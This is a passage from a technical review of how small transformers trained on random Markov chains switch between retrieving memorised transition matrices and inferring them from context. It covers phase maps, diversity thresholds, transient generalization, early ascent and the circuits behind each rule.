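Each rule so far assumes either that the chain is stored or that it is new. An ideal predictor that allowed for both possibilities could use the context to distinguish between them. Let $\rho$ be the prior probability that the chain is one of the $K$ in the training set. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the chain is stored, given the context, are the prior odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ multiplied by the probability of the context if the chain is stored and divided by its probability if the chain is new.

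Both probabilities break up into steps. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each state given the ones before it. For a stored chain those step-by-step probabilities are the predictions of bigram retrieval, and for a new chain they are the predictions of bigram inference. Taking logarithms, and leaving out the small contribution of the first state, gives

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{stored} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P(\text{new} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)} = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \ln \frac{P^{\text{ret}}_s(x_{s+1})}{P^{\text{inf}}_s(x_{s+1})},$$

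where $P^{\text{ret}}_s$ and $P^{\text{inf}}_s$ are the two rules' predictions after $s$ states. The sum is a running score of how much better retrieval has predicted the context so far. The ideal predictor converts the log-odds back into a probability and averages the two rules' predictions with that weight.

On a seen chain, the expected score is the total error of bigram inference minus that of bigram retrieval, using the errors calculated above. The inference total is about 7 nats after 20 states, 27 after 100 and 64 after 400, while the retrieval total can't exceed $\ln K$. With $K = 64$, the expected evidence that the chain is stored is therefore 2 or 3 nats after 20 states and about 23 after 100. With $K = 2{,}048$, it is below 1 nat after 20 states and about 19 after 100.

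On an unseen chain, the score falls to around −30 after 100 states for both values of $K$, because retrieval now makes the larger errors. In the long run, evidence that a chain is new grows in proportion to the context length, because retrieval uses the wrong matrix at every step. For a stored chain, the evidence grows only with the logarithm of the context length, because bigram inference also gets better at predicting the chain.

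Suppose the ideal predictor starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the chain is stored. On a new chain with $K = 64$, it first follows bigram retrieval, and its error rises as retrieval settles on a poor match. The odds become even once retrieval's total loss exceeds that of bigram inference by about 7 nats, which takes roughly 30 to 40 states. The weight then moves to bigram inference and the error falls. The predictor changes rules partway through the context even though its assumptions stay the same. Following retrieval first adds little to its total loss, which can exceed that of pure bigram inference by at most $\ln(1/(1-\rho))$, also about 7 nats here, where $\rho$ is the prior probability that the chain is stored.

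On a chain seen in training, the ideal predictor moves towards retrieval as the context grows. A network that retrieved stored chains at short context lengths but switched to counting transitions at longer ones would lose accuracy on its training data, unless it had stored those chains inaccurately.

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026) study a similar choice between hypotheses, using sequences in which the number of past states that affect the next one can vary. The optimal Bayesian predictor for these sequences is context-tree weighting, an algorithm that blends predictions based on longer and shorter histories. Zhou and colleagues construct a transformer with $D+2$ layers that exactly implements this algorithm when at most $D$ past states matter, and a two-layer transformer that approximates the blending. Transformers can therefore average predictions weighted by evidence, although this construction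 does not involve stored chains.

The training data here give a network no direct reason to learn to switch from bigram retrieval to inference on unseen chains. Every training sequence comes from a stored chain, so the prior that best fits the data is $\rho = 1$, and under that prior the ideal predictor never switches away from bigram retrieval. If a trained network does switch, the explanation must involve something other than minimizing training loss, such as limited memory or the order in which the network learned the rules. Wurgaft and colleagues also model a network as an average of a retrieval rule and an inference rule, but their weights come from training rather than from the context.

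The table below lists the best rule at four context lengths and, for seen chains, the second-best rule. The second-best rule matters when a network has not yet learned bigram retrieval or lacks the capacity for it.

| Context length | Seen chain: best rule | Seen chain: runner-up, $K = 64$ | Seen chain: runner-up, $K = 2{,}048$ | Unseen chain: best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bigram retrieval, barely ahead if $K = 2{,}048$ | bigram inference and unigram retrieval, level | bigram inference | bigram inference, barely ahead |
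| 20 | bigram retrieval | bigram inference, narrowly | bigram inference | bigram inference |
| 100 | bigram retrieval | bigram inference, narrowly | bigram inference | bigram inference |
| 400 | bigram retrieval | unigram retrieval | bigram inference | bigram inference |

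## Mapping the rules across training steps and number of chains

Bigram retrieval gives the lowest training loss, but real networks often match a different rule. Park and colleagues saved copies of each network at intervals during training and tested which rule each copy's predictions matched. They fixed the context length at 400 states and mapped the results by training steps and number of chains.

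### How to tell which rule a network matches

One test checks whether the order of the context matters. The network reads 400 states from a seen chain, and then the same states in random order. Only the bigram rules depend on the order. Park and colleagues score the effect as

$$\text{bigram use} = \frac{D_{\text{shuffled}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{stationary}}},$$

where each $D$ is the divergence of an estimated transition matrix from the true one. The denominator is the error of unigram inference with unlimited context. They average the score over many sequences and cut it off at 0 and 1. From the definitions of the rules, both unigram rules should score about 0 and bigram inference close to 1. Bigram retrieval can exceed 1 before the cut-off, because the shuffled pairs may match a wrong chain best.

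A separate test looks for stored matrices. Park and colleagues draw a fresh set of $K$ random matrices that played no part in training. They then take a sequence from a chain in neither set, build the matrix $\hat{T}$ from the network's predictions, and find the closest match to it in each set:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\min_{T \in \text{training set}} D(T \,\|\, \hat{T})}{\min_{T \in \text{fresh set}} D(T \,\|\, \hat{T})}.$$

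If the network uses a stored chain, $\hat{T}$ is almost equal to a training matrix and the score is near 1. If it uses only the context, the closest match is equally likely to be in either set and the score is near 0. The sets must be the same size because a larger set would usually contain a closer match.

The test chain must also be new. On a chain seen in training, the correct answer is itself a training matrix, so a network that counted transitions accurately would also end up near one. One line in the paper's appendix describes the test sequences as coming from seen chains, but the main text and the explanation beside the formula both require a new one. The test can also miss retrieval when the network is still averaging many stored matrices, because the average may not be close to any of them.

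The two scores divide the map into four regions, one for each rule. However, a network that had learned nothing and gave every state a probability of 0.1 would score zero on both tests, like unigram inference. Park and colleagues therefore also compute the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each rule. Each rule's divergence is low in its region of the map, and reversing the order of the two distributions barely changes this pattern.

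Even this comparison is weak evidence early in training. Gibson and colleagues point out that when $K$ is large, both unigram rules make nearly uniform predictions, so a network can resemble both at once.

The last method can detect a mixture of rules. Park and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted sum of the four rules' outputs and look for the weights $w_a$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sum_j \Big(P_{\text{network}}(j) - \sum_a w_a P_a(j)\Big)^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

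They fit the weights separately for each saved copy of each network, using sequences from seen chains. The weights can't be negative, so the fit can't use one rule's errors to cancel another's.

A fit with several adjustable weights might produce phases with any set of rules, so Park and colleagues repeated it with four arbitrary ones. The first always used the same random transition matrix, and the second always used the same random stationary distribution. The third gave each even-numbered state a probability of 0.2 and each odd-numbered state zero, and the fourth always predicted state 0. When the fit used only these rules, their weights stayed roughly constant through training and no phases appeared. When Park and colleagues fitted all eight rules together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight anywhere and the original four kept the same pattern.

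The average squared distance between the network's output and the fitted sum is around 0.001 across most of the map, rising to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. Park and colleagues compare these figures with 1, the total of the probabilities. The fit is very good even by the stricter comparison with a uniform guess, whose squared distance from the true row is about 0.08.

It is less conclusive at the boundary between the two bigram rules. After 400 states from a seen chain, their predictions differ by only about 0.016. A residual of 0.005 is nearly a third of that difference, so a weighted sum may only roughly describe a network halfway between the two rules.

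The fitted weights also give little indication of whether the network uses unigram or bigram retrieval when there are very few training chains. With four chains, 400 states are almost always enough for unigram retrieval to identify the right chain, so the two rules make the same predictions on seen chains. The shuffling test still distinguishes them.

### The map at 400 states

Early in training, every network is closest to unigram inference. What follows depends on the number of chains.

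| Number of chains | Early in training | Next | End of the run, about 108,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | unigram inference | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| 64 | unigram inference | bigram inference | bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | unigram inference | bigram inference, from about step 600 | bigram inference |

With many chains, the network switches abruptly to bigram inference. Its error drops at the same time on seen and unseen chains, as expected if it has begun to estimate transitions from the context. The same switch between the ideal rules would reduce the error from 0.34 to 0.08 nats.

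The timing of the drop hardly depends on $K$. By step 600, the network has trained on about 77,000 sequences, an average of 1,200 per chain when $K = 64$ but fewer than 40 when $K = 2{,}048$. The number of times each chain has recurred therefore can't determine the timing.

Shortly after the drop, at step 839, Park and colleagues compared networks trained on different numbers of chains. The error on seen chains rises slightly with $K$ because there are more chains to tell apart. The error on unseen chains falls slowly until $K = 64$, where it drops sharply. Above 64, the two errors are almost equal.

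Networks trained on an intermediate number of chains lose their ability to predict unseen chains as training continues. With 64 chains, the fitted weight moves from unigram inference to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly shifts to bigram retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on unseen chains falls at about step 600 and later rises again. With 2,048 chains, however, bigram retrieval never becomes noticeable during the run.

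The error on seen chains falls throughout training for every number of chains $K$, but the error on unseen chains can rise and fall. With $K = 16$ it rises and then falls, and with $K = 8$ it rises, falls and rises again. A single measurement late in training could miss most of these changes.

Park and colleagues gave networks from different phases a context that no chain in the training distribution would be likely to produce, the repeated states 0, 1, 2, and continued the sequence by always choosing the most probable next state. In the unigram inference phase, the network cannot follow the pattern because its prediction doesn't depend on the last state. In the bigram inference phase, it continues the pattern with 100% accuracy. Once further training has led to bigram retrieval, accuracy falls back to one third because the network now follows the stored chain whose transitions are most similar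 to those in the context.

Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases in their version of the experiment. They made each smaller training set a subset of the larger ones so that an unusual draw of chains would not cause differences between networks. Their loss curves contain plateaus close to the losses of the ideal rules. With few chains, the training loss flattens briefly near the loss of unigram retrieval, then settles at the loss of bigram retrieval. With many chains, it drops suddenly to the loss of bigram inference.

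To locate the threshold, they measured how much of the second layer's attention goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is the pattern bigram inference needs. As $K$ increases, this attention jumps from low to high at about 94 chains, close to Park and colleagues' threshold of 64 given the differences in setup. Near the threshold, $K$ alone does not determine the outcome. When they trained 64 networks with $K = 94$ and different random seeds, some developed the pattern early and others never did.

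Gibson and colleagues also estimate an upper threshold, at around 7,000 chains, above which a network would keep using bigram inference however long it trained. They extrapolated this figure because the change to bigram retrieval would take too long to observe near the threshold. If the estimate is right, Park and colleagues' 2,048-chain network would also have changed to bigram retrieval with enough training.

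### A threshold that moves with training

The map combines two findings first made in other tasks. The first is the diversity threshold, a switch that Raventós and colleagues found in linear regression in 2023. The second is that in-context learning can be transient. Singh and colleagues found this in the same year in transformers trained on a classification task, where accuracy on examples that required in-context learning rose and then declined while the training loss was still falling. The version seen here, in which the ability to predict unseen chains appears and then fades, is called transient generalization.

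On the map, the diversity threshold and transience both come from the boundary between bigram inference and bigram retrieval. This boundary slopes because networks trained on more chains take longer to change to retrieval. The threshold appears when comparing networks with different $K$ at one training step, and transience appears when following one network with an intermediate $K$ through training.

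The threshold therefore depends on when in training it is measured. At step 839 it is near 64 chains, but by the end of the run the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains have lost much of their ability to predict new chains, so the threshold is higher. Park and colleagues note this effect and describe it as the transpose of transience. The threshold is also near 64 when each network is judged at the point in training where it did best on unseen chains. A reported threshold needs to come with the number of training steps or a note that it refers to the best point in the run.

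### Predicting errors on new chains

If the fitted weights describe what a network does, they should also predict its errors on chains not used in the fit. Park and colleagues tested this by applying the weights fitted on seen chains to the four rules' predictions on sequences from new chains. The calculation does not use the network's output on the new chains.

The predicted error follows the real one closely. For $K = 64$, it falls when bigram inference appears and climbs as the weight moves to bigram retrieval. The method also works for a network with $K = 128$ and a different position encoding. When bigram inference appears in that network, it barely changes the error on seen chains but greatly reduces the error on unseen ones.

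For the ideal rules at 400 states and $K = 64$, replacing bigram inference with bigram retrieval reduces the error on seen chains by about 0.08 nats but raises the error on unseen chains by about 0.5 nats. Training responds only to the error on seen chains, so the training loss can improve steadily while predictions on unseen chains get much worse.

This prediction goes from one kind of sequence to another at the same point in training, so it doesn't forecast which rule the network will use later. The real networks consistently do slightly better on new chains than the weighted sum. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may use retrieval more when a sequence comes from a seen chain. They did not test this directly, but the direction of the discrepancy fits the idea, since an ideal predictor that allowed for new chains would also give retrieval less weight on those chains.

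### What moves the boundaries

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different networks and chains. Most of these variations changed the minimum number of chains at which bigram inference appears.

| Change from the standard setup | Approximate threshold for bigram inference |
|---|---|
| None (width 64, ten states) | 64 |
| Network width 256 | 1,024 |
| Feedforward layers with 16 hidden units instead of 256 | 32 |
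| Feedforward layers with 1,024 hidden units | above 64 |
| Learned position embeddings | 256 |
| Two states per chain | almost never appears, even at 2,048 |
| One attention head, or 16 | little change |

The feedforward results are the most direct evidence that storage capacity matters. Earlier work on language models suggested that feedforward layers store much of what a network memorises, and Park and colleagues expected the same here. Shrinking these layers suppressed both retrieval rules and let bigram inference appear with only 32 chains. Enlarging them had the opposite effect, and the network trained on 64 chains never reached bigram inference.

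A wider network can also store more matrices. Retrieval appears sooner in a wide network, and bigram inference then never gets established unless there are many more chains. Park and colleagues argue that width does not make bigram inference itself harder to implement.

The position embedding affects how easily attention can find the state just before the current one. The standard networks use rotary embeddings, which build the distance between two positions into the attention score. Learned embeddings start as unrelated vectors, one for each position, so the network has to learn from the data which positions are neighbours. Unigram retrieval doesn't depend on this information, and it dominates for much longer with learned embeddings. In the 128-chain network with learned embeddings, both bigram rules appeared long after unigram retrieval.

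In one experiment, each token the network received stood for the latest transition instead of the latest state. This required 110 distinct tokens, 100 for the possible transitions and ten for the possible first states, which have no predecessor. The network could then count transitions by counting tokens, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. The underlying chains were unchanged, so the phase must depend on how hard it is for the network to extract pairs of states from the sequence.

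The result for two states is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues attribute it to how easily the network can store such small matrices, which is plausible because each has only two free probabilities. But 2,048 stored matrices also densely cover the space of possible matrices. If each matrix is a point in a square, with its two free probabilities as coordinates, neighboring points among 2,048 random ones are typically about 0.02 apart. A network that estimates the probabilities from a sequence of 400 states, with about 200 visits to each state, has a typical error of about 0.03. Retrieval and inference therefore make almost the same predictions, even for a new chain, so matching retrieval would not imply poor generalization.

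Changing the batch size from 128 to 64 or 256 made no significant difference, and neither did gradually raising and lowering the learning rate. Gibson and colleagues also found all four phases in every variation they tried except the one-layer network.

### Why model size gives opposite answers

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues reported that larger transformers develop general in-context learning where smaller ones do not. Park and colleagues at first found the same when they trained networks of different widths for 10,000 steps each. The wider networks predicted unseen chains better, and there seemed to be a minimum size for generalization. When they repeated the comparison with equal computation, the minimum size disappeared and smaller networks reached bigram inference with fewer chains. They concluded that their first result was misleading.

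The two comparisons give each network a different amount of training. Park and colleagues estimate a run's computation as six times the number of weights times the number of states processed. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so with the same computation it trains for about a sixteenth as many steps. The standard network of width 64 trains for 107,978 steps, and a network of width 256 trains for roughly 6,700.

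Wider networks generally learn more per step, so if every network stops at the same step, some narrow ones may not yet have reached bigram inference. This makes bigram inference seem to require a wide network. When every network gets the same computation instead, the narrow ones have enough steps to reach it, and the wide networks' greater capacity for retrieval becomes the more visible difference.

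Neither comparison isolates the effect of network size, but they are not equally open to doubt. In the equal-computation experiments, wide networks trained for fewer steps and so had less time to change from inference to retrieval. This should have favoured inference, yet the wide networks showed less of it. The rise in the threshold from 64 to 1,024 chains depends much less on when the run ends, because it concerns whether bigram inference appears at any point in training.

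In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) report an independent test on quite different chains. These chains have 30 states and much sparser matrices, in which a few transitions from each state have most of the probability. They trained networks with widths from 8 to 512 on 1 to 10,000 chains, using sequences of 1,000 states, and measured the loss on new chains near the end of the sequence.

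Large networks trained on few chains memorized the training matrices and did poorly on new ones. Large networks trained on many chains generalized, and the change from memorizing to generalizing was sudden. Networks of width 32 or less did neither, even when trained on many chains.

Every network trained for the same 10,000 steps, so this last result may not show a minimum size. By Park and colleagues' argument, some of the narrow networks might have generalized with longer training. There may also be a real limit. Lepage and colleagues note that a width of 32 is about the number of states, and a much narrower network cannot give each of the 30 states its own independent direction. Training the narrow networks for longer would help distinguish between these explanations.

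One experiment used a single chain but randomly relabelled its states before each training sequence, so that state 7 in one sequence might be state 22 in the next. Networks trained this way predicted new chains about as well as networks trained with a new random transition matrix for every sequence. Without relabelling, networks trained on the one chain quickly overfitted. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to relabel 30 states, far too many for a network to store separately. Diversity therefore depends on the number of different transition matrices used in training, and these do not have to come from independently drawn chains.

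Lepage and colleagues also tested whether networks that do well on unseen chains from the training distribution do well on other kinds of chains. A network with ordinary learned state embeddings did well on new chains as sparse as the ones in training, but its error rose substantially on less sparse ones. It also did worse when the new chains had fewer states. Giving each sequence a new set of random, mutually perpendicular vectors for its states made the network more robust and let it handle chains with more than twice as many states as in training. This version needed four layers instead of two and twice as many training steps, and it was slightly worse on chains like the training ones.

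### Sampling the matrices behind the predictions

Comparing next-state probabilities has a basic limitation. For Markov chains, a Bayesian predictor's output depends only on the average of the transition matrices it considers possible. Two predictors could assign very different probabilities to individual matrices and still make the same prediction, if the averages agreed. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use a method called predictive Monte Carlo to look at the whole distribution of matrices. (A Bayes-filtered transformer is their name for one trained on sequences from randomly chosen tasks.)

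The method needs only the network's output. It starts with a short prompt or none, then repeatedly samples the next state from the network's predicted probabilities and adds it to the sequence. After many steps, counting the transitions in the sequence, with a small pseudo-count, gives one transition matrix. Repeating the procedure gives a collection of matrices, which approximates the network's implicit prior if there was no prompt and the posterior if there was one.

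If the network follows bigram retrieval, each generated sequence settles on one stored chain, so the sequences' transition matrices cluster around those in the training set. If it follows bigram inference, transitions that happen to occur early become more likely later, and each sequence settles on a different matrix. Under ideal bigram inference, these matrices are distributed like new draws from the flat Dirichlet distribution.

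Aswadi and colleagues compare the generated matrices with both possibilities using the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|U-V\| - \mathbb{E}\|U-U'\| - \mathbb{E}\|V-V'\|,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are matrices sampled from the network and $V$ and $V'$ are sampled from the reference distribution. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

With four training chains, the matrices generated without a prompt matched the training set. Those generated after a prompt of eight states matched the retrieval posterior, whether or not the prompt came from a training chain. As the number of chains grew, the matrices moved away from the retrieval posterior and towards the inference posterior, which reproduces the diversity threshold. With eight chains, the matrices moved towards the inference posterior early in training and towards the retrieval posterior later, which reproduces transient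 generalization.

These results make it less likely that either effect is an artefact of comparing average predictions. They do not confirm where the boundaries lie, since Park and colleagues place most of the transience between 32 and 1,024 chains. The agreement with the retrieval reference was also less clear for Markov chains than for the urn and regression tasks in Aswadi and colleagues' study.

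The method depends on an assumption that nobody has verified for these networks. The sampled matrices are true draws from an implicit posterior only if two conditions hold: the network's probability for a whole sequence must depend only on the first state and the transition counts, and the generated sequences must keep returning to every state. An ideal Bayesian predictor for these chains satisfies both conditions, but a trained network only approximates such a predictor. Where the samples agree with a known reference, the agreement is evidence that the method worked. Where they match neither reference, as happened with unseen regression problems, Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

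## What changes as the context grows

At a context of 400 states, each trained network matches one rule. Park and colleagues also kept the weights of individual networks fixed and varied only the context length. As the context grows, the error always falls on seen chains, but it can rise and then fall on unseen ones.

A network's accuracy can change with context length even if its prediction rule stays the same. Park and colleagues plotted the errors of several networks and the four ideal rules against context length. Within each phase, the network's curve follows that of the dominant rule on both seen and unseen chains, and the match is closest for bigram inference. A network using bigram inference predicts better after 400 states than after 20 because it has more transitions to count.

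When context length and training steps are varied together at $K = 64$, the error on seen chains falls as either increases. The error on unseen chains drops and then rises again over training, as it does on the 400-state map. More surprisingly, in two other settings the network seems to change rules partway through a sequence.

### Early ascent

In 2021, Xie and colleagues reported that a few worked examples in a prompt can increase a model's prediction error before further examples reduce it. Researchers call this early ascent. In 2024, Lin and Lee proposed an explanation using linear regression. In their model, the training tasks scatter around several centres, so a new task is unlikely but possible. A few examples may point the predictor to the wrong centre, but more examples let it learn the actual task.

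Park and colleagues reproduce early ascent on unseen Markov chains. In their summary of results, they report it at $K = 32$ after long training, but elsewhere they describe it at $K = 16$ and step 26,357, about a quarter of the way through the run. Both descriptions could be correct, since the effect could easily occur in both networks.

Their explanation has two stages. At short context lengths the network uses bigram retrieval, so it soon settles on a stored chain, which must be the wrong one. Ideal bigram retrieval needs about 8 transitions to single out a chain when $K = 16$ and about 10 when $K = 32$, so most of the rise should be over within 20 states. The wrong chain's transition matrix has an error of 0.7 nats or more on Park and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.53 for uniform guessing.

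One proposed explanation for the recovery is that the network moves to unigram inference as the context grows. The error of unigram inference approaches 0.47 nats, so the recovery is modest. The network stops making confident mistakes, but it still doesn't use the transitions between states. Bigram retrieval alone could not produce this recovery, because more context only increases its confidence in the wrong chain.

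The network falls back on unigram inference, even though bigram inference would have an error of only about 0.10 nats at 400 states, probably because networks trained on 16 or 32 chains never go through a bigram inference phase. Unigram inference is the only context-only rule they have used. If networks fall back on whatever inference rule they learned earlier, those trained on 64 chains should fall back on bigram inference. But at 400 states, the 64-chain network's error on new chains keeps climbing as retrieval takes over, so any such fallback must be weak.

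In the 400-state map, networks trained on few chains still give predictions late in training that are close to those of a stored matrix when they read a new chain. The change to unigram inference is therefore probably incomplete at a context length of 400 states, or it happens later.

Park and colleagues compare the similar rise and fall over training at $K = 16$ with double descent, where a model's test error peaks and then falls again as the model grows or trains longer. They don't explain why more training on 16 chains should help with a new one.

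### Bounded efficacy

Park and colleagues' other example uses shuffled contexts, as a counterpart to Min and colleagues' experiments with wrongly labelled examples. Wrongly labelled examples help a language model at first, but adding more soon brings no further benefit. Lin and Lee named this pattern bounded efficacy.

In the Markov version, the network reads the states of a sequence in random order. At short context lengths, it mostly uses unigram retrieval, which ignores order, so it can still find the right chain. At longer lengths, it mostly uses bigram inference and learns the scrambled transitions. The error then stops falling and rises slightly.

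Park and colleagues describe these errors as out-of-distribution. But the explanation only works if the sequence comes from a chain seen in training, because otherwise there would be no right matrix to retrieve. So the shuffling is presumably what puts the sequence outside the training distribution.

After shuffling, the states that follow any given state are random draws from the whole context. Bigram inference counts these states, so it estimates the same overall state frequencies that unigram inference predicts. Its estimate is much noisier because it uses only about a tenth of the data for each state. After 400 shuffled states, its error is about 0.4 nats (measured in the direction of the training loss), slightly worse than uniform guessing.

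Ideal unigram retrieval has a much lower error than bigram inference on the same context, about 0.05 nats at 400 states for $K = 64$ and 0.2 for $K = 2{,}048$. Switching completely from unigram retrieval to bigram inference would therefore raise the error a lot, but Park and colleagues describe a slight rise. Either the network still relies heavily on retrieval, or bigram inference takes over before retrieval has become accurate.

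A network can show this effect only if it has learned both rules. On the 400-state map, the phases for these rules meet near the threshold number of chains, at about the time bigram inference first appears. Gibson and colleagues call this meeting point a triple point because unigram inference borders it too. Bounded efficacy should be easiest to find there. It should disappear if further training moves the network to bigram retrieval, which cannot reliably use a shuffled context.

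### How the boundaries move

The published results fix some points along the context axis but not a full boundary.

| Network | Short context | Long context | Error as context grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K = 16$ at step 26,357, or $K = 32$ after long training; new chain | bigram retrieval | unigram inference | rises, then falls |
| Network in the bigram inference phase; new chain | bigram inference | bigram inference | falls |
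| Mixture of unigram retrieval and bigram inference; shuffled context | unigram retrieval | bigram inference | falls, then levels off or rises slightly |

Early ascent occurs only if the network has trained long enough for bigram retrieval to dominate at short context lengths and the number of chains is limited. In the standard setup, networks trained on many more than 64 chains adopt bigram inference and keep it for a long time, so their error on new chains falls as the context grows. Park and colleagues do not report the number of chains $K$ or the training step at which early ascent first appears or disappears.

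They also don't give the context length at which either change of rule occurs, but the ideal rules indicate when the context should contain enough evidence for retrieval to work.

| Number of chains | Transitions for bigram retrieval to single out a chain | States for unigram retrieval to do so |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 85 |
| 32 | 10 | 115 |
| 64 | 12 | 150 |

These lengths suggest that the initial rise in early ascent should take ten or twenty states. The initial improvement in bounded efficacy should take a hundred or more, unless bigram inference ends it sooner.

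The ideal errors also suggest at which context lengths bigram retrieval should start to replace bigram inference, since training favours the change most where it reduces the loss most. With $K = 64$, replacing inference with retrieval on seen chains reduces the loss by about 0.06 nats at 5 states, 0.27 at 20, 0.2 at 100 and 0.08 at 400. With $K = 2{,}048$, the reduction is almost zero at 5 states, 0.12 at 20 and again about 0.2 at 100.

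If a network can adjust its rules separately at each context length, retrieval should therefore take over first at a few dozen states when $K = 64$, and at somewhat longer contexts when $K$ is larger, so tests at 400 states would detect the change late. If the network uses the same mixture at every length, the change should happen at all lengths at the same time. The experiment with $K = 64$ covers both context length and training time, but Park and colleagues discuss only how its results change over training.

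### Fixed weights or a gate

The weighted sum that Park and colleagues fit to a network's output gives each rule one mixing weight for all sequences. A more flexible version lets the mixing weights depend on the context:

$$P(j) = \sum_a w_a(x_1,\dots,x_t)\,P_a(j \mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

A network that worked this way would need a gate, a computation that sets each rule's share based on the context. The question is whether the results can be explained without one.

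Early ascent on its own does not. A sum with fixed weights can change its behaviour because the rules in it change. For example, take a sum that always gives 80% of the weight to bigram retrieval and 20% to bigram inference. On a new chain, its error starts at about 0.4 nats, again in the direction of the training loss. It rises to about 0.6 if retrieval settles on a stored chain with no resemblance to the new one. As bigram inference learns the real transitions, the error falls back towards 0.4. (A stored chain with some resemblance would make the peak lower.)

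This explanation fails if the other rule is unigram inference, as Park and colleagues say of their networks. Unigram inference improves very little with context, so the error of the same 80/20 sum would stay near 0.6. If those networks end up using unigram inference on new chains, their mixing weights must change along the sequence.

The mixing weights would have to depend on the contents of the sequence, in particular on how well the stored chains fit it. If the weights depended on context length alone, a network that used retrieval early and inference late would do the same on seen chains. Its error on those chains would then rise to about 0.47 nats on Park and colleagues' measure, but the error falls as the context grows.

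The ideal predictor that allows for new chains has such a gate. If $K = 16$ and the gate starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the chain is stored, unigram inference would catch up on a new chain after roughly 35 states. Each tenfold increase in the initial odds would delay this by about 9 states. A change of rule in the first 60 or so states would be consistent with weighing the evidence. A change at 300 states would require initial odds of more than $10^{30}$ to 1, so a cruder mechanism would be more likely.

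The other evidence for a gate is that real networks do slightly better than the fitted sum on unseen chains. Park and colleagues conjecture that bigram retrieval develops on top of bigram inference, along with a circuit that triggers retrieval preferentially on seen chains. If so, the weights fitted on seen chains would overestimate how much the network relies on retrieval for unseen ones.

If this is right, the gate at 400 states is weak. When a network mixes bigram retrieval and bigram inference, moving ten percentage points of weight from retrieval to inference lowers the error on a new chain by about 0.1 nats. A slight discrepancy would correspond to a shift of only a few percentage points.

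There is also an explanation with no gate at all. Park and colleagues add probabilities, but a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts before converting the total into probabilities. Its output may therefore be closer to a product of the rules:

$$P(j) \propto P_{\text{ret}}(j)^{\,w}\; P_{\text{inf}}(j)^{\,1-w}.$$

On seen chains at 400 states, the two bigram rules make similar predictions, so a sum and a product of them would fit almost equally well. The rules disagree on new chains, where the sum has an error of about 0.28 nats on Park and colleagues' measure and the product about 0.22, given equal weights, a very long context and an unrelated stored chain. A network that multiplied the rules with fixed weights would therefore also do better than the fitted sum predicts.

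Early ascent might also have an explanation that doesn't involve a gate. Gibson and colleagues describe the bigram retrieval circuit as averaging its evidence over all the transitions it has seen. Unlike the log-likelihood in the ideal rule, an average doesn't grow with the length of the context. After a few transitions from a new chain, one stored chain may fit much better than the others by chance, but after hundreds, several may fit about equally badly per transition, and the network might blend them.

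A blend of many stored chains is nearly uniform, with an error of about 0.5 nats on Park and colleagues' measure, so it would be easy to mistake for unigram inference. This is only a possibility, but their procedure could test it because it already estimates a full transition matrix from contexts that end in each of the ten states. Its rows should be almost identical under unigram inference, whereas a blend of a few stored chains would give different rows.

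Incomplete memory could lead a network to learn a gate, even though every training sequence comes from a chain in the training set. Gibson and colleagues estimate that, beyond about 256 chains, the share of chains that a network eventually memorises declines as $K$ increases. A chain that the network has not memorised is effectively new to it, so retrieving the memorised chains and inferring the others would reduce the training loss.

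This can hardly be the reason at $K = 16$. Although Park and colleagues' chains have unequal frequencies, the rarest of the 16 should have supplied about 13,000 sequences by step 26,357. That gives the network ample opportunity to memorise every chain, yet the change of rule is supposed to occur in this setting too.

Gibson and colleagues write the output as a weighted sum of two circuits with a gate between them, but they use this equation to explain how circuits compete during training. The gate is a learned number that does not depend on the context. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that one transformer can choose between algorithms, or even between regression and classification, according to its prompt. It describes how the transformer selects the right rule as an open question.

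### The range the experiments cover

Most of the evidence about phases cannot show a change of rule within a sequence. Park and colleagues use a context of 400 states for their main maps and fit the mixing weights only on seen chains. The most direct test for a gate would be to fit the weights separately at each context length, and separately for seen and unseen chains. If the weights are fixed, all of these fits should give the same values.

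Gibson and colleagues' maps average over positions and weight seen and unseen chains equally, so a network that retrieved on one kind of chain and inferred on the other would appear halfway between the rules. Their attention measurements use only seen chains, so they can't show whether the attention pattern changes on unseen ones.

Context length also affects which rules an experiment can distinguish. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tests transformers trained on a mixture of ordinary Markov chains and chains in which the next state depends on the last two or three. On sequences from ordinary chains, bigram and trigram predictions differ more as the context gets shorter, because trigram counts divide the same context among many more combinations of states. Short contexts are therefore best for telling these two rules apart. Bigram retrieval and bigram inference, however, are hard to distinguish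 at very short lengths when $K$ is large, and their predictions converge again at very long lengths on chains seen in training.

Neither group mapped the phases beyond the training length. Longer contexts would contain distances between positions that were absent from training, so a change in behaviour at those lengths might come from the position encoding.

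## The circuits behind each rule

Gibson and colleagues also looked inside their networks and found that each rule's predictions depend on a different circuit, meaning a different set of connections between layers.

| Rule | First attention layer | First feedforward layer | Second attention layer | Second feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | averages all states | turns frequencies into a prediction | not needed | not needed |
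| Unigram retrieval | averages all states | combines the average with the current state | minor role | helps to decode a stored row |
| Bigram inference | copies the previous state | re-encodes the pair | averages the states that followed earlier visits | turns the average into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | copies the previous state | embeds the pair | averages all the embeddings | decodes a stored row |

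### Averaging single states

In both unigram circuits, the first attention layer averages the state vectors across the context with almost equal weights, so its output reflects how often each state has occurred. For the context A B A C A B C A, an equally weighted average is half the vector for A plus a quarter each of the vectors for B and C.

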